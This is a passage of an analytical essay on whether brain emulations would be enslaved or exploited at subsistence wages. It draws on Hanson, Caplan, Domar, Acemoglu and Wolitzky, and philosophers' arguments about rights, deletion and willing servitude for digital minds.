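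He argues that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under another group's government, and slaves. He therefore recommends letting uploads live and work among ordinary people, and lend, borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warns against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as software that someone owns. A footnote extends the argument to any artificial intelligence capable of wanting to revolt.

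The warning gives owners only a weak selfish reason for restraint. A firm that enslaves a thousand emulations gets all the profit but bears only a small part of the added risk of revolt, so firms would act on the danger only if a law made them. An owner who believed Caplan's prediction of docile slaves would also see little danger.

Debt could create the same kind of division. If humans lived on loan repayments and nearly all the borrowers were emulations, humans would be a creditor class and emulations a debtor class, and every default would set them against each other. In his later book, Hanson expects lineages to become units of finance. If lineages paid for their own copies, the division would be less clear, but humans would lose much of the income that was supposed to make up for their lost wages.

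## Whether legal freedom matters at a subsistence wage

An emulation who pays her lender everything above her running costs has no more to spend than an owned one. If wages fall far enough, the same could be true of an emulation with no debts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises this possibility in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he suggests that digital minds might live much like slaves without literally being slaves, and that competition might select minds that like living that way.

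Much would depend on who decided how the work felt. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from the same chapter, points out that an emulation's mood would be easy to change with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. In the lightly regulated economy he considers, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood got the most work done. He doesn't claim to know whether that would be joyful eagerness or a sullen, anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. If it were joyful eagerness, he thinks emulations could live in something close to paradise.

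A self-owning emulation who worked as a lawyer could legally refuse to have her mood changed. But if other lawyers accepted the change and did 5 per cent more work for the same pay, she would lose clients to them. On a subsistence wage, she couldn't lose many before she failed to pay for her hardware, so her legal freedom would let her choose only between accepting the change and being evicted.

In the reading group's discussion, Hanson rejected the comparison with slavery: "Having a low wage is just not like being a slave." He argued that most people who ever lived were poor and that their lives were not like those of slaves. He added that poor emulations would not have to feel pain, hunger, cold or sickness "unless they wanted them". Another reader asked what the difference was, since the poor also have to do work they hate for other people to survive. Hanson answered that most of the poor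 in history were not employees.

An emulation would have less independence than many of those people. A poor peasant with a plot of land could feed himself without an employer, while an emulation would have to rent a computer for every hour she ran. Hanson's point about pain is stronger, but his phrase "unless they wanted them" applies only to an emulation who controls her own settings, and an owned emulation would not control hers.

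*The Age of Em* reminds readers that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan objected to this kind of reassurance on Econlib, arguing that a middle-class American would feel worse on hearing it about their own child's future.

### What an owner gains

Hanson also argues that low wages would make slavery hardly worth the trouble. To see why, compare an owned worker with a free one who could do the same job. The owner saves the free worker's wage, but has to pay for upkeep and for whatever stops the owned worker from refusing or escaping. An unwilling worker may also do less work, or do it badly. For each worker, then:

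owner's gain = free wage − upkeep − cost of enforcement − lost output

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* supposes that an emulation costs $10 a year to create and run, and that the market wage is $100. An owner would then gain $90 a year from each worker, before subtracting enforcement costs and lost output. At a wage of $10.10, the owner would gain ten cents.

The table adds two invented costs. Enforcement costs $1 a year, and an owned worker produces 10 per cent less than a free one, whose output is worth what she earns.

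| Free wage | Wage minus upkeep | Owner's gain after both costs | Loss of output that would cancel the gain if enforcement were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90 | $79 | 90 per cent |
| $40 | $30 | $25 | 75 per cent |
| $11 | $1 | a loss of $1.10 | 9 per cent |
| $10.10 | $0.10 | a loss of $1.91 | 1 per cent |

On these assumptions, slavery is profitable at any wage above about $12.20. Hanson's prediction that wages would settle within a factor of four of running costs allows a wage of up to $40, while his later guess of 10 per cent above subsistence gives $11. The argument that slavery would be unprofitable therefore depends on the lower forecast.

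At $10.10, very small obstacles would discourage an owner. A reader of Overcoming Bias considered a wage only 0.1 per cent above subsistence and noted that a monitoring program costing 0.1 per cent of the worker's upkeep would use up the whole surplus. The same reader thought that a slight customer preference for work done by free emulations, or a minor legal hurdle, would also be enough to discourage ownership.

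The amount of lost output is harder to guess. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* found that farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition all rose substantially in the Russian Empire after it freed the serfs in 1861. A likely reason for the gains on farms was the end of the "ratchet effect". Serfs who produced more one year could expect their landlord to demand more the next, so they had reason to hold back. A University of Kent summary of research on serfdom also reports that forced labour reduced productivity, innovation and living standards.

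Owners of emulations might avoid part of this loss. If they could test copies to measure a worker's ability, as Caplan expects, the worker would gain little by hiding it. The Russian evidence supports Hanson's argument only to the extent that emulations could still hold back some of their ability.

### Why Russian landlords wanted serfs

Hanson's argument has a historical basis in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) by the economist Evsey Domar, published as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* in 1970. Domar argued that an owner would free a slave out of self-interest only if the extra output from free labour exceeded its extra cost, which is the same comparison as above but without enforcement.

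Domar considered a country with plenty of good, free land. A peasant there can farm for himself, so he won't work for a landlord who pays less than he could grow on his own. If the landlord pays as much as the peasant could grow, nothing is left over as rent. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two of them can. A government that wants a landowning class in such a country has to stop the peasants from moving.

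He thought this had happened in Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars and could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land and expected peasants to support them. After 1552, the conquest of the Volga region opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country in large numbers. Landowners competed for those who stayed. Over the hundred years after 1550, the government, under pressure from its soldiers, gradually took away the peasants' right to leave and so turned free peasants into serfs.

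The economist Paul Krugman gave a short version of this history in 2006, which Hanson quotes in his post. Krugman begins with gunpowder, which made the steppe nomads less dangerous and so opened rich land to settlers. He adds that nobody gains by enslaving a man whose free wage would barely cover his food, housing and clothes. By 1300, when western Europe was crowded and poor, serfdom there had "withered away from lack of interest".

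Domar described the same end to slavery. As the population grows, the free wage falls towards subsistence, until a free worker costs little more than a slave and is less trouble. Owners then have no reason to keep slaves, and the slaves "become free provided they stay poor". Emulations could reach this point sooner because they can multiply much faster than peasants. Hanson said in an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, that high wages had tempted slavers in the past.

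Domar did not think economics settled the matter. Governments could impose serfdom even where free land had run out, as happened in Russian Ukraine in the eighteenth century, as long as workers still produced much more than their keep. He also had trouble explaining what followed the Black Death in England. The plague arrived in 1348 and made labour very scarce, which in his theory should have tempted landlords to bring serfdom back, but English peasants became freer.

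Domar's explanation was political. Some estates must have lost more peasants than others, so landlords who needed new workers would have wanted peasants to be able to move, while those who had lost fewer would not. Because landlords were divided, they could not put much pressure on the government. Domar also considered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need land but few workers. The figures he could find did not show an expansion of sheep breeding in the century after the plague.

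In *Why I Am an Economist (Sigh)*, Krugman asked why a labour shortage sometimes raises wages and sometimes leads the powerful to stop workers from leaving. He was not satisfied with explanations made to fit one country, but he wrote that he knew of no general model that could answer the question and could not see how to begin making one.

### Why scarcity can push either way

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) supplies part of such a model. An employer decides how much to spend on coercion, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or courts that favor employers. At the same time, the employer offers the worker a contract, with a payment if the work succeeds and possibly a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses suffers the coercion, escapes, and takes her best alternative. The contract therefore only has to be as good for her as that alternative minus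 the harm from refusing.

Coercion in this model makes people work harder. The employer pays when the work succeeds, and effort makes success more likely, so an employer who wants more effort has to pay more often. Threats reduce what the employer has to pay each time, so they are most useful to employers who want the most effort. Workers with good alternatives work less hard and face less coercion.

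A labour shortage raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more tempting. But it also improves the jobs they could escape to, which makes coercion less rewarding. Coercion increases if the value of a worker's output rises by more than the value of her alternative.

A plague that makes labor scarce could either weaken or strengthen serfdom, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a serf produces goods worth 100 a year for his landlord and could earn the equivalent of 60 elsewhere, a gap of 40. In western Europe, a plague raises the value of his output to 120, but it also raises what he could earn elsewhere to 90, because towns are short of workers too. The gap shrinks to 30, and landlords coerce less. In eastern Europe, western buyers want grain and the towns are few and weak, so his output rises to 140 and his earnings elsewhere would rise only to 70. That widens the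 gap to 70, and landlords coerce more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a difference of this kind may explain why serfdom declined in the west and grew in the east as populations fell.

In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested Domar's idea with 1757 data on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages. Studying a single serf society let them hold many political differences constant. They found that, on balance, more land per worker increased coercion, and that the effect was much larger once they counted the labour of animals. The effect weakened as land became more plentiful. This supports Domar for one eastern economy, but it can't show what would have happened in a country where serfs had better places to go.

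Copying emulations would make labour abundant, so both effects would run in reverse. The value of their work would fall, which would reduce coercion, but their alternatives would also get worse, which would increase it. Hanson's argument relies on the first effect. It works if competition brings the value of a worker's output down almost to the cost of running her, because an owner would then have hardly anything to take.

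The model also assumes that a worker can escape if she is willing to suffer for it. A serf could walk to a town, but an emulation on a machine with no outside connection could not leave, so the alternatives that may have freed serfs in western Europe would not help her. Higher wages would benefit a free emulation but would only make the captive one more valuable to her captor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that as the cost of coercion approaches zero, employers push effort towards its maximum, beyond the point where the extra output is worth the strain on the worker.

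The Overcoming Bias reader who thought monitoring would use up the profit also suggested another way to make enforcement nearly free. An owner could raise one emulation under constant punishment, copy it, and only pretend that the copies would suffer the same. Spread over a million copies, $1 million spent on the first emulation would add $1 to the cost of each.

### Workers who earn more than their upkeep

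Even if most emulations earned little more than their upkeep, some would earn far more. In his io9 interview, Hanson divides the wage for a job into three parts: the cost of hardware, a share of the cost of training, and enough to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. The last two parts might come to ten cents for a clerk but could be large for a specialist.

Suppose training a patent lawyer costs the equivalent of $1 million a year, and 100,000 workers are copied from the trained scan, called a template. Each copy must earn $10 a year above her $10 upkeep to cover the training. An owner who paid for the training would need that extra $10 to recover his costs, so it gives him no special reason to own her. But a thief who stole the template would avoid the training cost and could make up to $10 a year from each copy, or $1 million in total, less the cost of hiding and controlling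 them.

The reward is greater if no other lineage can do the job. Suppose the patent lawyers can then charge $40 each. After upkeep and training, $20 per copy remains, or $2 million a year for the whole lineage. If the lawyers own themselves, they can keep this money or spend it on leisure. Otherwise it goes to their owner, so legal freedom is worth $2 million a year to this lineage.

Such workers would also have the most to fear from an owner. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, more productive employers use more coercion because they earn more from each bit of extra effort, so a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer. A slave market leaves slaves worse off because it moves them to the employers who can pay the most, who are also the ones who coerce the most.

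Owners might also be able to cut upkeep below what a free worker would accept. If the $10 covers eight hours of work and sixteen of rest, an owner who ended each copy after its shift would spend about $3.33 for the same work. If many free emulations accepted such short lives, as Hanson expects, competition would already have pushed the free wage down to match. If few did, owners who ended copies without their consent would save about $6.67 on each worker, far more than ten cents.

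### The warning about minimum wages

Hanson argues that a minimum wage or a limit on copying, both often suggested to prevent poverty among emulations, would make enslaving them more profitable. If such a law held wages at $100 a year while upkeep stayed at $10, an employer could save up to $90 a year on each hidden slave, and more people would be tempted to run stolen copies. To catch them, Hanson writes, the authorities might have to keep inspecting every object that could contain a computer. He thinks letting wages fall close to subsistence would protect emulations from slavery much more reliably.

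The hidden workers need not be slaves, though. Hanson told io9 that business people would evade a minimum wage with hidden copies of themselves. If such a copy willingly works for $10.10, forcing someone else to do the job for $10 saves only ten cents, however high the legal minimum is. Where willing copies are easy to find, a minimum wage might therefore produce an illegal market for low-paid but free labour rather than many slaves. Those workers would still be in danger, because someone whose job is illegal can't easily go to court over unpaid wages or cruelty.

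The risk of slavery would be greater in trades where few people agreed to be copied. If few lawyers agreed, for example, their wages would stay high even without a minimum wage and even if clerks earned little. An employer who wanted a hidden lawyer might then have to steal one.

Hanson's remedy would also make free workers poorer. If wages fell from $100 to $10.10, each would lose $89.90 a year so that criminals had less reason to enslave others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many hidden slaves there would otherwise be and how many the police could find, and Hanson estimates neither. He expects wages to fall to subsistence without any policy, in which case nobody would have to make this choice.

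### What freedom is worth when it doesn't raise pay

If wages do fall to $10.10, a free clerk has ten cents a year that an owned clerk lacks. At a thousandth of human speed she would cost a cent a year to run, so each year of work would pay for ten years of slow retirement. She would experience those ten years as less than four days, but they might be long enough for the market to improve or a bad employer to go out of business.

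The philosopher Karl Widerquist sets a higher standard in *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade*, arguing that people take part in an economy voluntarily only if they have a reasonable alternative to working on other people's projects. He concludes that the most effective way to provide that alternative in a modern economy is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not. By his standard, a clerk with four days of savings does not work voluntarily, whatever the terms of her contract.

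If every emulation received a basic income, a lineage could claim more money by making more copies. A member of the *Superintelligence* reading group suggested paying each lineage a single income, however many members it had. That would remove this incentive to copy, but each member of a large lineage might receive almost nothing, and the lineage could withhold a member's share.

The right to quit has some value even without a good alternative. In Britain, breaking an employment contract was a crime until 1875, so workers who earned wages could still be prosecuted for leaving, according to INET's *Between Free and Forced Labor*, which describes work by the economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman. A clerk who can leave a cruel employer for a decent one gains something even if both pay $10.10. Her ability to leave also gives her employer a reason to treat her better, though a weak one if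 a thousand other clerks are waiting for the job.

Control over pain could matter much more than the ten cents. A free clerk can switch off her physical pain, whereas an owned clerk's owner can inflict it. Bostrom also thinks it could be desirable for workers to be able to escape into death if life became permanently worse than not existing. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break, more than 49 years away, will be her death. A self-owning emulation in that position could stop, but an owned one might have to continue to the end, and her owner could then restart her.

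Comparing the wages of free and owned emulations would not reveal any of these differences. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coerced workers can earn about as much as free ones and still be much worse off, because they work harder and have accepted terms they would have refused without coercion.

The behavior of former slaves in the United States after emancipation gives some idea of how much they valued freedom. In *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), the economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that hours of work per person among rural black Southerners fell by between 28 and 37 per cent after slavery ended. Women and children spent less time in the fields, and many adults worked shorter days. Most freed people were still very poor, but they gave up a large amount of possible income to have more time. Under slavery, planters had forced them to do extra work that they would not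 choose to do for wages once they were free.

An emulation at subsistence could not make the same choice. If her upkeep stayed at $10, a clerk who earned $10.10 could cut her hours by only 1 per cent and still cover it. If she earned $11, she could cut them by 9 per cent. These percentages match the last column of the table because a free worker would buy leisure with the same surplus that an owner would take. The part of freedom that Ransom and Sutch measured would therefore be worth little at $10.10. Their figures don't cover protection from whipping or from the sale of one's children.

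In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers always lose more from coercion than employers gain, because coercion is an inefficient way to transfer benefits.

This matters for Hanson's argument because an owner's profit doesn't include the worker's loss. Owning the clerk may be worth only ten cents to a buyer, even if she values her freedom above everything else she has. She still couldn't outbid him, because she too can offer only ten cents. Low profits would make slavery less common but no less harmful to those still enslaved. They would also make a ban cheap for employers, who would lose only the ten cents they gained from each slave.

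In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to another person's arbitrary power, which gives a reason to object even to an owner who never hurts anyone. A slave with a kind master may do as she likes, but only because he allows it. She has to watch his moods and keep him happy, since he could change his mind. By this definition, an emulated clerk with an owner is unfree as soon as she starts running, even if her work is pleasant and she feels no pain.

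Legal freedom alone might not satisfy Pettit's definition either. If the only firm that could run the clerk could also raise her rent or shut her down whenever it liked, she would have to keep that firm happy in much the same way. To have no master, she would need to be able to move her data to another host and know that the old one had not kept a copy.

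## The case for giving emulations the rights of persons

Caplan and Hanson argue mainly about what employers would do if the law let them choose. Several philosophers have asked what the law should do, starting from what an emulation would share with a human being.

### The argument from no relevant difference

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue from two premises. The first is that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The second is that some possible artificial minds don't differ from human beings in any relevant way. It follows that those minds deserve about as much moral consideration as humans do. Anyone who wants to treat an emulated lawyer worse than a human one therefore has to name a relevant difference between them, and ancestry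 or place of birth isn't enough.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social facts bear directly on a being's rights, such as whether it can reason or suffer and what relationships it has. What it is made of matters only if it affects those facts. They imagine replacing a small part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that makes exactly the same contribution to her psychology and doesn't change her relationships. She would keep her rights, and surgeons could repeat the procedure until nothing biological was left without her losing them at any step.

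This argument shows only that some possible artificial minds would have human rights. An emulation would be one of them only if it shared the traits that matter. An accurate emulation of the lawyer would reason as she does, make plans and remember her husband. Whether it would feel anything is less certain, and the replacement argument can't settle this because it assumes that the artificial parts preserve consciousness.

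### Doubts about consciousness

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports that the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has considered whether consciousness depends on how brain cells convert information between electrical and chemical form. If it does, a model that reproduced only the wiring and firing of neurons might act like the lawyer but feel nothing. Researchers disagree about a related question, according to *Biostasis*, a roadmap for research on preserving and reviving people. Some think software only has to reproduce what each relevant part of the brain does with its inputs. Others think the parts must physically affect one another as they do in a brain, which might require specially built chips.

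Bostrom and Shulman say in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, though they offer all their propositions tentatively. The physicist Kent thinks, in *Replication Ethics* (2017), that there are no firm facts about consciousness that could settle the question.

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who has written about the ethics of emulation, hopes a human emulation's answers to researchers' questions would provide evidence of whether it was conscious and in pain. But a faithful emulation of a woman who believes she is conscious would say it was conscious whether or not it felt anything. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* made a similar point about survival, saying that an accurate emulation of someone enthusiastic about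 emulation would still be enthusiastic.

The law might have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone knew whether they were conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think it reasonable to put the chance that an emulation is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that its interests matter as much as a human's below 1 per cent. Both figures are judgements. But even at 1 per cent, someone who enslaved a million copies of the lawyer would be taking a 1 per cent chance of enslaving a million people. Bradley and Saad note that nobody would let an airline take risks like that.

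Giving rights to something that feels nothing could also do harm. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a passenger who rescues a cute robot that begs for help while a human stranger drowns. They recommend not creating minds whose moral status is unclear, which would rule out emulations for now. If people made emulations anyway and they turned out to feel nothing, a ban on torturing them would do humans little harm, but giving them votes and a guaranteed income could do a great deal.

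### Owing one's existence to someone

An owner might accept that an emulation is conscious and still say that she owes him her life because he paid to start her. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. Its maker stops maintaining it so he can spend the $10 on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare him to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The boy had a happy life and would never have existed if his parents had expected to keep paying, but that doesn't excuse them. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that people who create a humanlike mind owe it more than they owe a stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and much of its character.

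This makes Hanson's start-up loans look odd, since parents don't bill their children for the cost of having them. But a copy of the lawyer, unlike a child, would remember agreeing to the loan. How far that agreement could bind her is partly a question about contracts.

### Flawed versions

A law that protected only successful emulations would not protect the failed attempts that came before them. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested assuming that any emulation could have the same mental processes as the original. On that assumption, researchers should give virtual mice virtual painkillers.

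He also warned that an emulation might have legal rights but a life not worth living, or be unable to say what it wanted. He asked when anyone should switch off such an emulation, and whether to store it indefinitely instead. In 2025 Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, still counted discarding imperfect emulations among the main ethical issues. If a damaged version of the lawyer is a person, it might be killing to delete her and cruel to run her. Pausing her would stop any suffering and leave a chance of repair, but someone would have to pay for the storage and eventually decide what to do with her.

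Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds the first successful emulation, called Emma, from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She needs millions of years' worth of processing before she can think coherently, and then lives through about 10 million years of tests in under two calendar years. The company deceives her, erases her memories, makes her afraid of unwanted thoughts and deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad find ten kinds of wrong in this, from creating her at all to denying her a vote.

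Much of Emma's long confusion comes from her not being a copy of any one person. A faithful emulation of the lawyer would start with a working mind, so engineers might need far less trial and error. But they would still have to find the settings that made the model work, and they might discover that some settings were wrong only by running it.

### Depending on whoever runs the computer

Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change successful emulations, that they might have no control over the hardware that keeps them alive, and that a thief could copy them without leaving a trace.

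Chomanski uses a thought experiment to explain when it would be acceptable to create someone so vulnerable. A genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but Balthasar will hold, for life, a device that can alter the child's personality or kill the child at any time. Accepting would be permissible if everyone always acted justly and wrong if everyone were cruel. Chomanski thinks the answer for ordinary people depends on whether institutions can restrain both Balthasar and the officials who supervise him.

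Chomanski adapts a definition on which someone is extremely vulnerable if she needs something to live well and can get it from only one person, who is free to refuse. An emulation would be safer with more hosts to choose from, or with laws limiting when a host could shut her down. He therefore prefers several competing institutions to one central protector.

The Gizmodo writer had earlier proposed seven rights for humanlike emulations, including the right not to be shut down or edited against one's will and the right to decide whether to be copied. Together, these rights would let an emulation largely own itself, but they would not give it the money for a computer to run on.

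### Hughes's demand and Hanson's reply

The bioethicist James Hughes wanted the law to deal with money too. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called the future described in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". He and Hanson argued about it by email in 2006, and a journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

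Hughes wanted a basic income, taxes that moved wealth from rich to poor whether human or emulated, and rules to slow the change. He also suggested labour laws that would limit everyone to 50 hours of work a week, ban employers from using drugs or chips to make workers loyal, and require emulations to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves.

Hanson denied that he opposed regulation or redistribution. He said that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the easiest to analyse. But he wanted to know whom Hughes counted as poor. A million copies with $10 each would be very poor individually, but as a lineage they would have $10 million. Humans would have higher incomes than emulations but would need much more to live on. When Hughes said he wanted a roughly equal society, Hanson asked what should be equal.

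He also argued that wages could rise far above the cost of an emulation only if the law prevented the vast majority of emulations from existing. If employers spent $1 billion a year on emulated workers regardless of the wage, they would hire 100 million at $10 a year each but only 10 million at $100, so 90 million fewer emulations would exist.

Hughes agreed that such laws would reduce copying and was willing to limit copying directly. He said that people have rights only once they exist. Hanson thought that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so the missing 90 million should count against the laws, though not necessarily enough to decide the matter.

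Hanson's objection applies to high wages, but much less to some of the protections Hughes wanted, such as the rule about computing time. If emulations keep 30 per cent of their computing time, employers pay the same upkeep for 70 per cent as much work, so each hour of work costs about 43 per cent more. But if employers' total spending stays at $1 billion and each emulation still costs $10 a year, employers can still support 100 million emulations, who would do less work and have more time to themselves. Hanson guessed that regulators might raise wages to ten times the unregulated level before evasion defeated them, so a 43 per cent rise in the cost of work looks feasible.

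### Votes, incomes and blame

Giving emulations the rights of persons would be simpler if one emulation could not become many. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into a million on 1 November, each of whom claims unemployment benefit and votes the next day. On 3 November they merge back into one being, which keeps the million payments and may well have decided the election. Emulations might not be able to merge, but the short-lived workers Hanson expects could still vote before they ended.

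Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce reliable supporters, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Suppose a country had a thousand unrelated people and one lineage of a million copies. The lineage would control the chamber for bodies but have one vote out of 1,001 in the other. If laws had to pass both chambers, the lineage could not rule everyone else, but it could not pass laws to protect itself either. Hanson thought copies would soon differ enough that the law should mostly treat them as separate people. A vote shared between copies who had lived separate lives for fifty years would make little sense.

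Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law may treat two beings differently even if they matter equally. For example, it might limit the political power of copies that somebody made illegally in large numbers. But almost every emulated worker would be a copy, so a government that wanted to keep emulations from voting could extend the exception to most of them.

A basic income raises a similar difficulty. Human population growth could take generations to overwhelm one, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that with digital minds the problem would arise almost at once. If the income paid only for the lawyer's slow existence, at $20 a year, the same fund could support a thousand times as many people, but a lineage that doubled every hour would grow that much in ten hours. Sandberg has also raised the possibility of a right to run in real time, so that an emulation can talk to the people she knows,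 which would cost the full $20,000 a year.

The law could instead require whoever starts a copy to provide for her, as Schwitzgebel and Garza's comparison with parents suggests. At 5 per cent interest, a deposit of $400 would pay to keep the lawyer running at a slow speed indefinitely. The deposit is a fiftieth of the cost of starting her, so requiring it would probably prevent few copies from being made, and growth in the number of copies would no longer drain a public fund.

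Courts would also have to decide which copies to blame for a crime. If the lawyer steals from a client on Tuesday, a copy made on Wednesday remembers the theft, but a copy made on Monday does not. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share responsibility, much as people answer for what their earlier selves did. That seems fairer for Wednesday's copies than for Monday's. It could also turn a ten-year sentence for one theft into 10,000 years in prison if a thousand copies each served it. Having the copies split the cost of repaying the client would avoid this.

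### Whether deletion is killing

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that deleting an emulation is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, because someone can restore it from a backup. He suspects that nobody could copy a biological brain this way, which would make killing a human different. One advantage of his view is that courts could apply it without knowing whether emulations are conscious. But it does not excuse torture, because a backup cannot undo pain that a copy has already felt.

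Bradley and Saad regard the deleted copies of Emma as separate people whom the company probably wronged. They say keeping backups would only partly help, since it would create more minds that somebody might later destroy. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the death of someone unique is more of a tragedy than the killing of one of five beings who split from a single being ten minutes earlier.

People may disagree about deleting emulations because the loss depends on how long the emulation has lived since its last backup, and on whether anyone ever runs that backup. If a lawyer's copy starts at nine and someone deletes her at ten past, running a backup from nine restores all but ten minutes of her life. If she has lived for ten years since the backup, running it brings back a younger woman who has never met the friends she made in those years.

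Kent asks whether running exactly the same life many times is worth more than running it once. Bostrom and Shulman think two runs contain twice as much experience. This question would not arise for most emulated workers, though, because copies who spent the day with different clients would have different experiences.

In experiments on emulations, consent may matter as much as having a backup. Live Science reports that it is an open question whether an emulation could rightly volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment, expecting researchers to delete the suffering copy and start a backup. The copy would remember volunteering, but she might want to stop a few hours later. If she is a person, the researchers can't simply rely on her earlier consent.

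### The willing servant

An employer could avoid such refusals by finding or making workers who never want to stop. Bradley and Saad report that the philosopher Steve Petersen defends making them. He imagines a machine, the "Person-o-matic", that produces artificial people to order, and argues that it is permissible to use it to make people who want to serve us more than anything else. They would spend their lives doing what they most wanted. Someone else would have given them this desire, but nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shape their first desires.

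In a 2020 paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza answered with the case of Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that wants to dive into the sun. It enjoys the dive, knows its makers gave it this wish, and believes it is freely acting on its deepest values. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial enough, Sun Probe's eagerness to die for it would show a lack of self-respect, and its makers would be wrong to create it. Bradley and Saad add that makers might wrong a servant by giving it no chance to reflect on its values and change them. In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales also objects on grounds of autonomy.

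Petersen's defence depends on the premise that nobody wrongs a servant by giving her a life that satisfies her deepest desires, whoever put those desires there. Schwitzgebel and Bales disagree. They think a happy servant can still lack something her makers owed her, either enough self-respect to refuse a pointless sacrifice or a real chance to form her own aims.

Emulations fit neither example exactly, because each begins as a copy of someone who already has a life. If an employer edits the lawyer until she loves drafting contracts all day, her happiness afterwards can't show that she agreed to the editing, because it changed a woman who wanted other things. Bradley and Saad make the same point about Emma, whose consent would come from the process that required it.

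An employer might instead scan a butler who already loves his work. He formed that attachment himself and had years to reconsider it, so the objection about implanted desires doesn't apply. But Bostrom and Shulman worry that, with enough demand for compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could copy himself into a huge exploited class. One devoted butler does little harm to anyone else, but a million copies of him could put every butler who wants time off out of work. This is one reason they think informed consent would not reliably protect digital minds.

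The law could let the butler's copies serve and still give them wages and the right to quit. If they really love the work, their employer would lose little, and those who changed their minds could leave. The right to quit would protect the edited lawyer much less, because she might never think of using it, so the law would have to control the editing.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a person see the effects of a change to her mind and then approve or veto it. An unedited copy of the lawyer could spend an afternoon with the edited one and decide whether the change should stand. If the unedited copy said no, however, the law would have to either allow the change anyway or require its reversal against the wishes of the edited lawyer, who was happy as she was.

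## Whether coercion gets good work from skilled people

An employer with no willing servants could try to frighten unwilling ones into working. Caplan and Hanson disagree about whether fear would get good work out of someone like the emulated lawyer, and much of their economic dispute depends on the answer. If fear made her a worse lawyer, the lost output could cancel out what an owner saved on her wage.

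In his exchange with Caplan on Econlib, Hanson argued that threats of pain seem useful only for "the most routine and physical of labor". Employers who want people to think carefully, take the initiative or persuade others mostly use other means. He thought the best comparison for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive today, and he asked who believed that torture would make them more productive in the long run. Caplan replied that he believed it would if they weren't free to quit.

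Caplan objects that the research Hanson relies on studies people who can quit. A firm that terrorises free programmers loses them, so its methods will look bad even if terrified programmers write good code. This criticism is fair, but it only removes evidence against coercion. Caplan offers Stalin's nuclear scientists as evidence that coercion works. When Hanson said that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for high productivity, Caplan answered that the camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies, so their low output shows little about what an owner who wants results could get from slaves.

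Another of Caplan's readers, Hesse Kassel, argued more generally that slaves should produce at least as much as free workers, because an owner can offer every reward an employer can and also use the whip. If Kassel is wrong, being owned must make the rewards less effective. A third reader, John Hare, suggested that fear of disagreeing might be the reason. He had once employed a prisoner on work release who couldn't safely disagree with him, because even a baseless complaint would have sent the man back to jail. The same man worked better for him after his release. This is only one case, but the same fear would make skilled workers less useful. A lawyer who feared her owner might not tell him that his contract was badly drafted.

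### Effort and care

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argues that pain can make people work harder but not more carefully, and that rewards are better at getting care. In his model, an owner who wants profit will therefore use overseers and whips for heavy, simple work, such as carrying ore. For work that takes more care, such as tending vines, the owner will supervise less and offer rewards, including the prospect of freedom (manumission).

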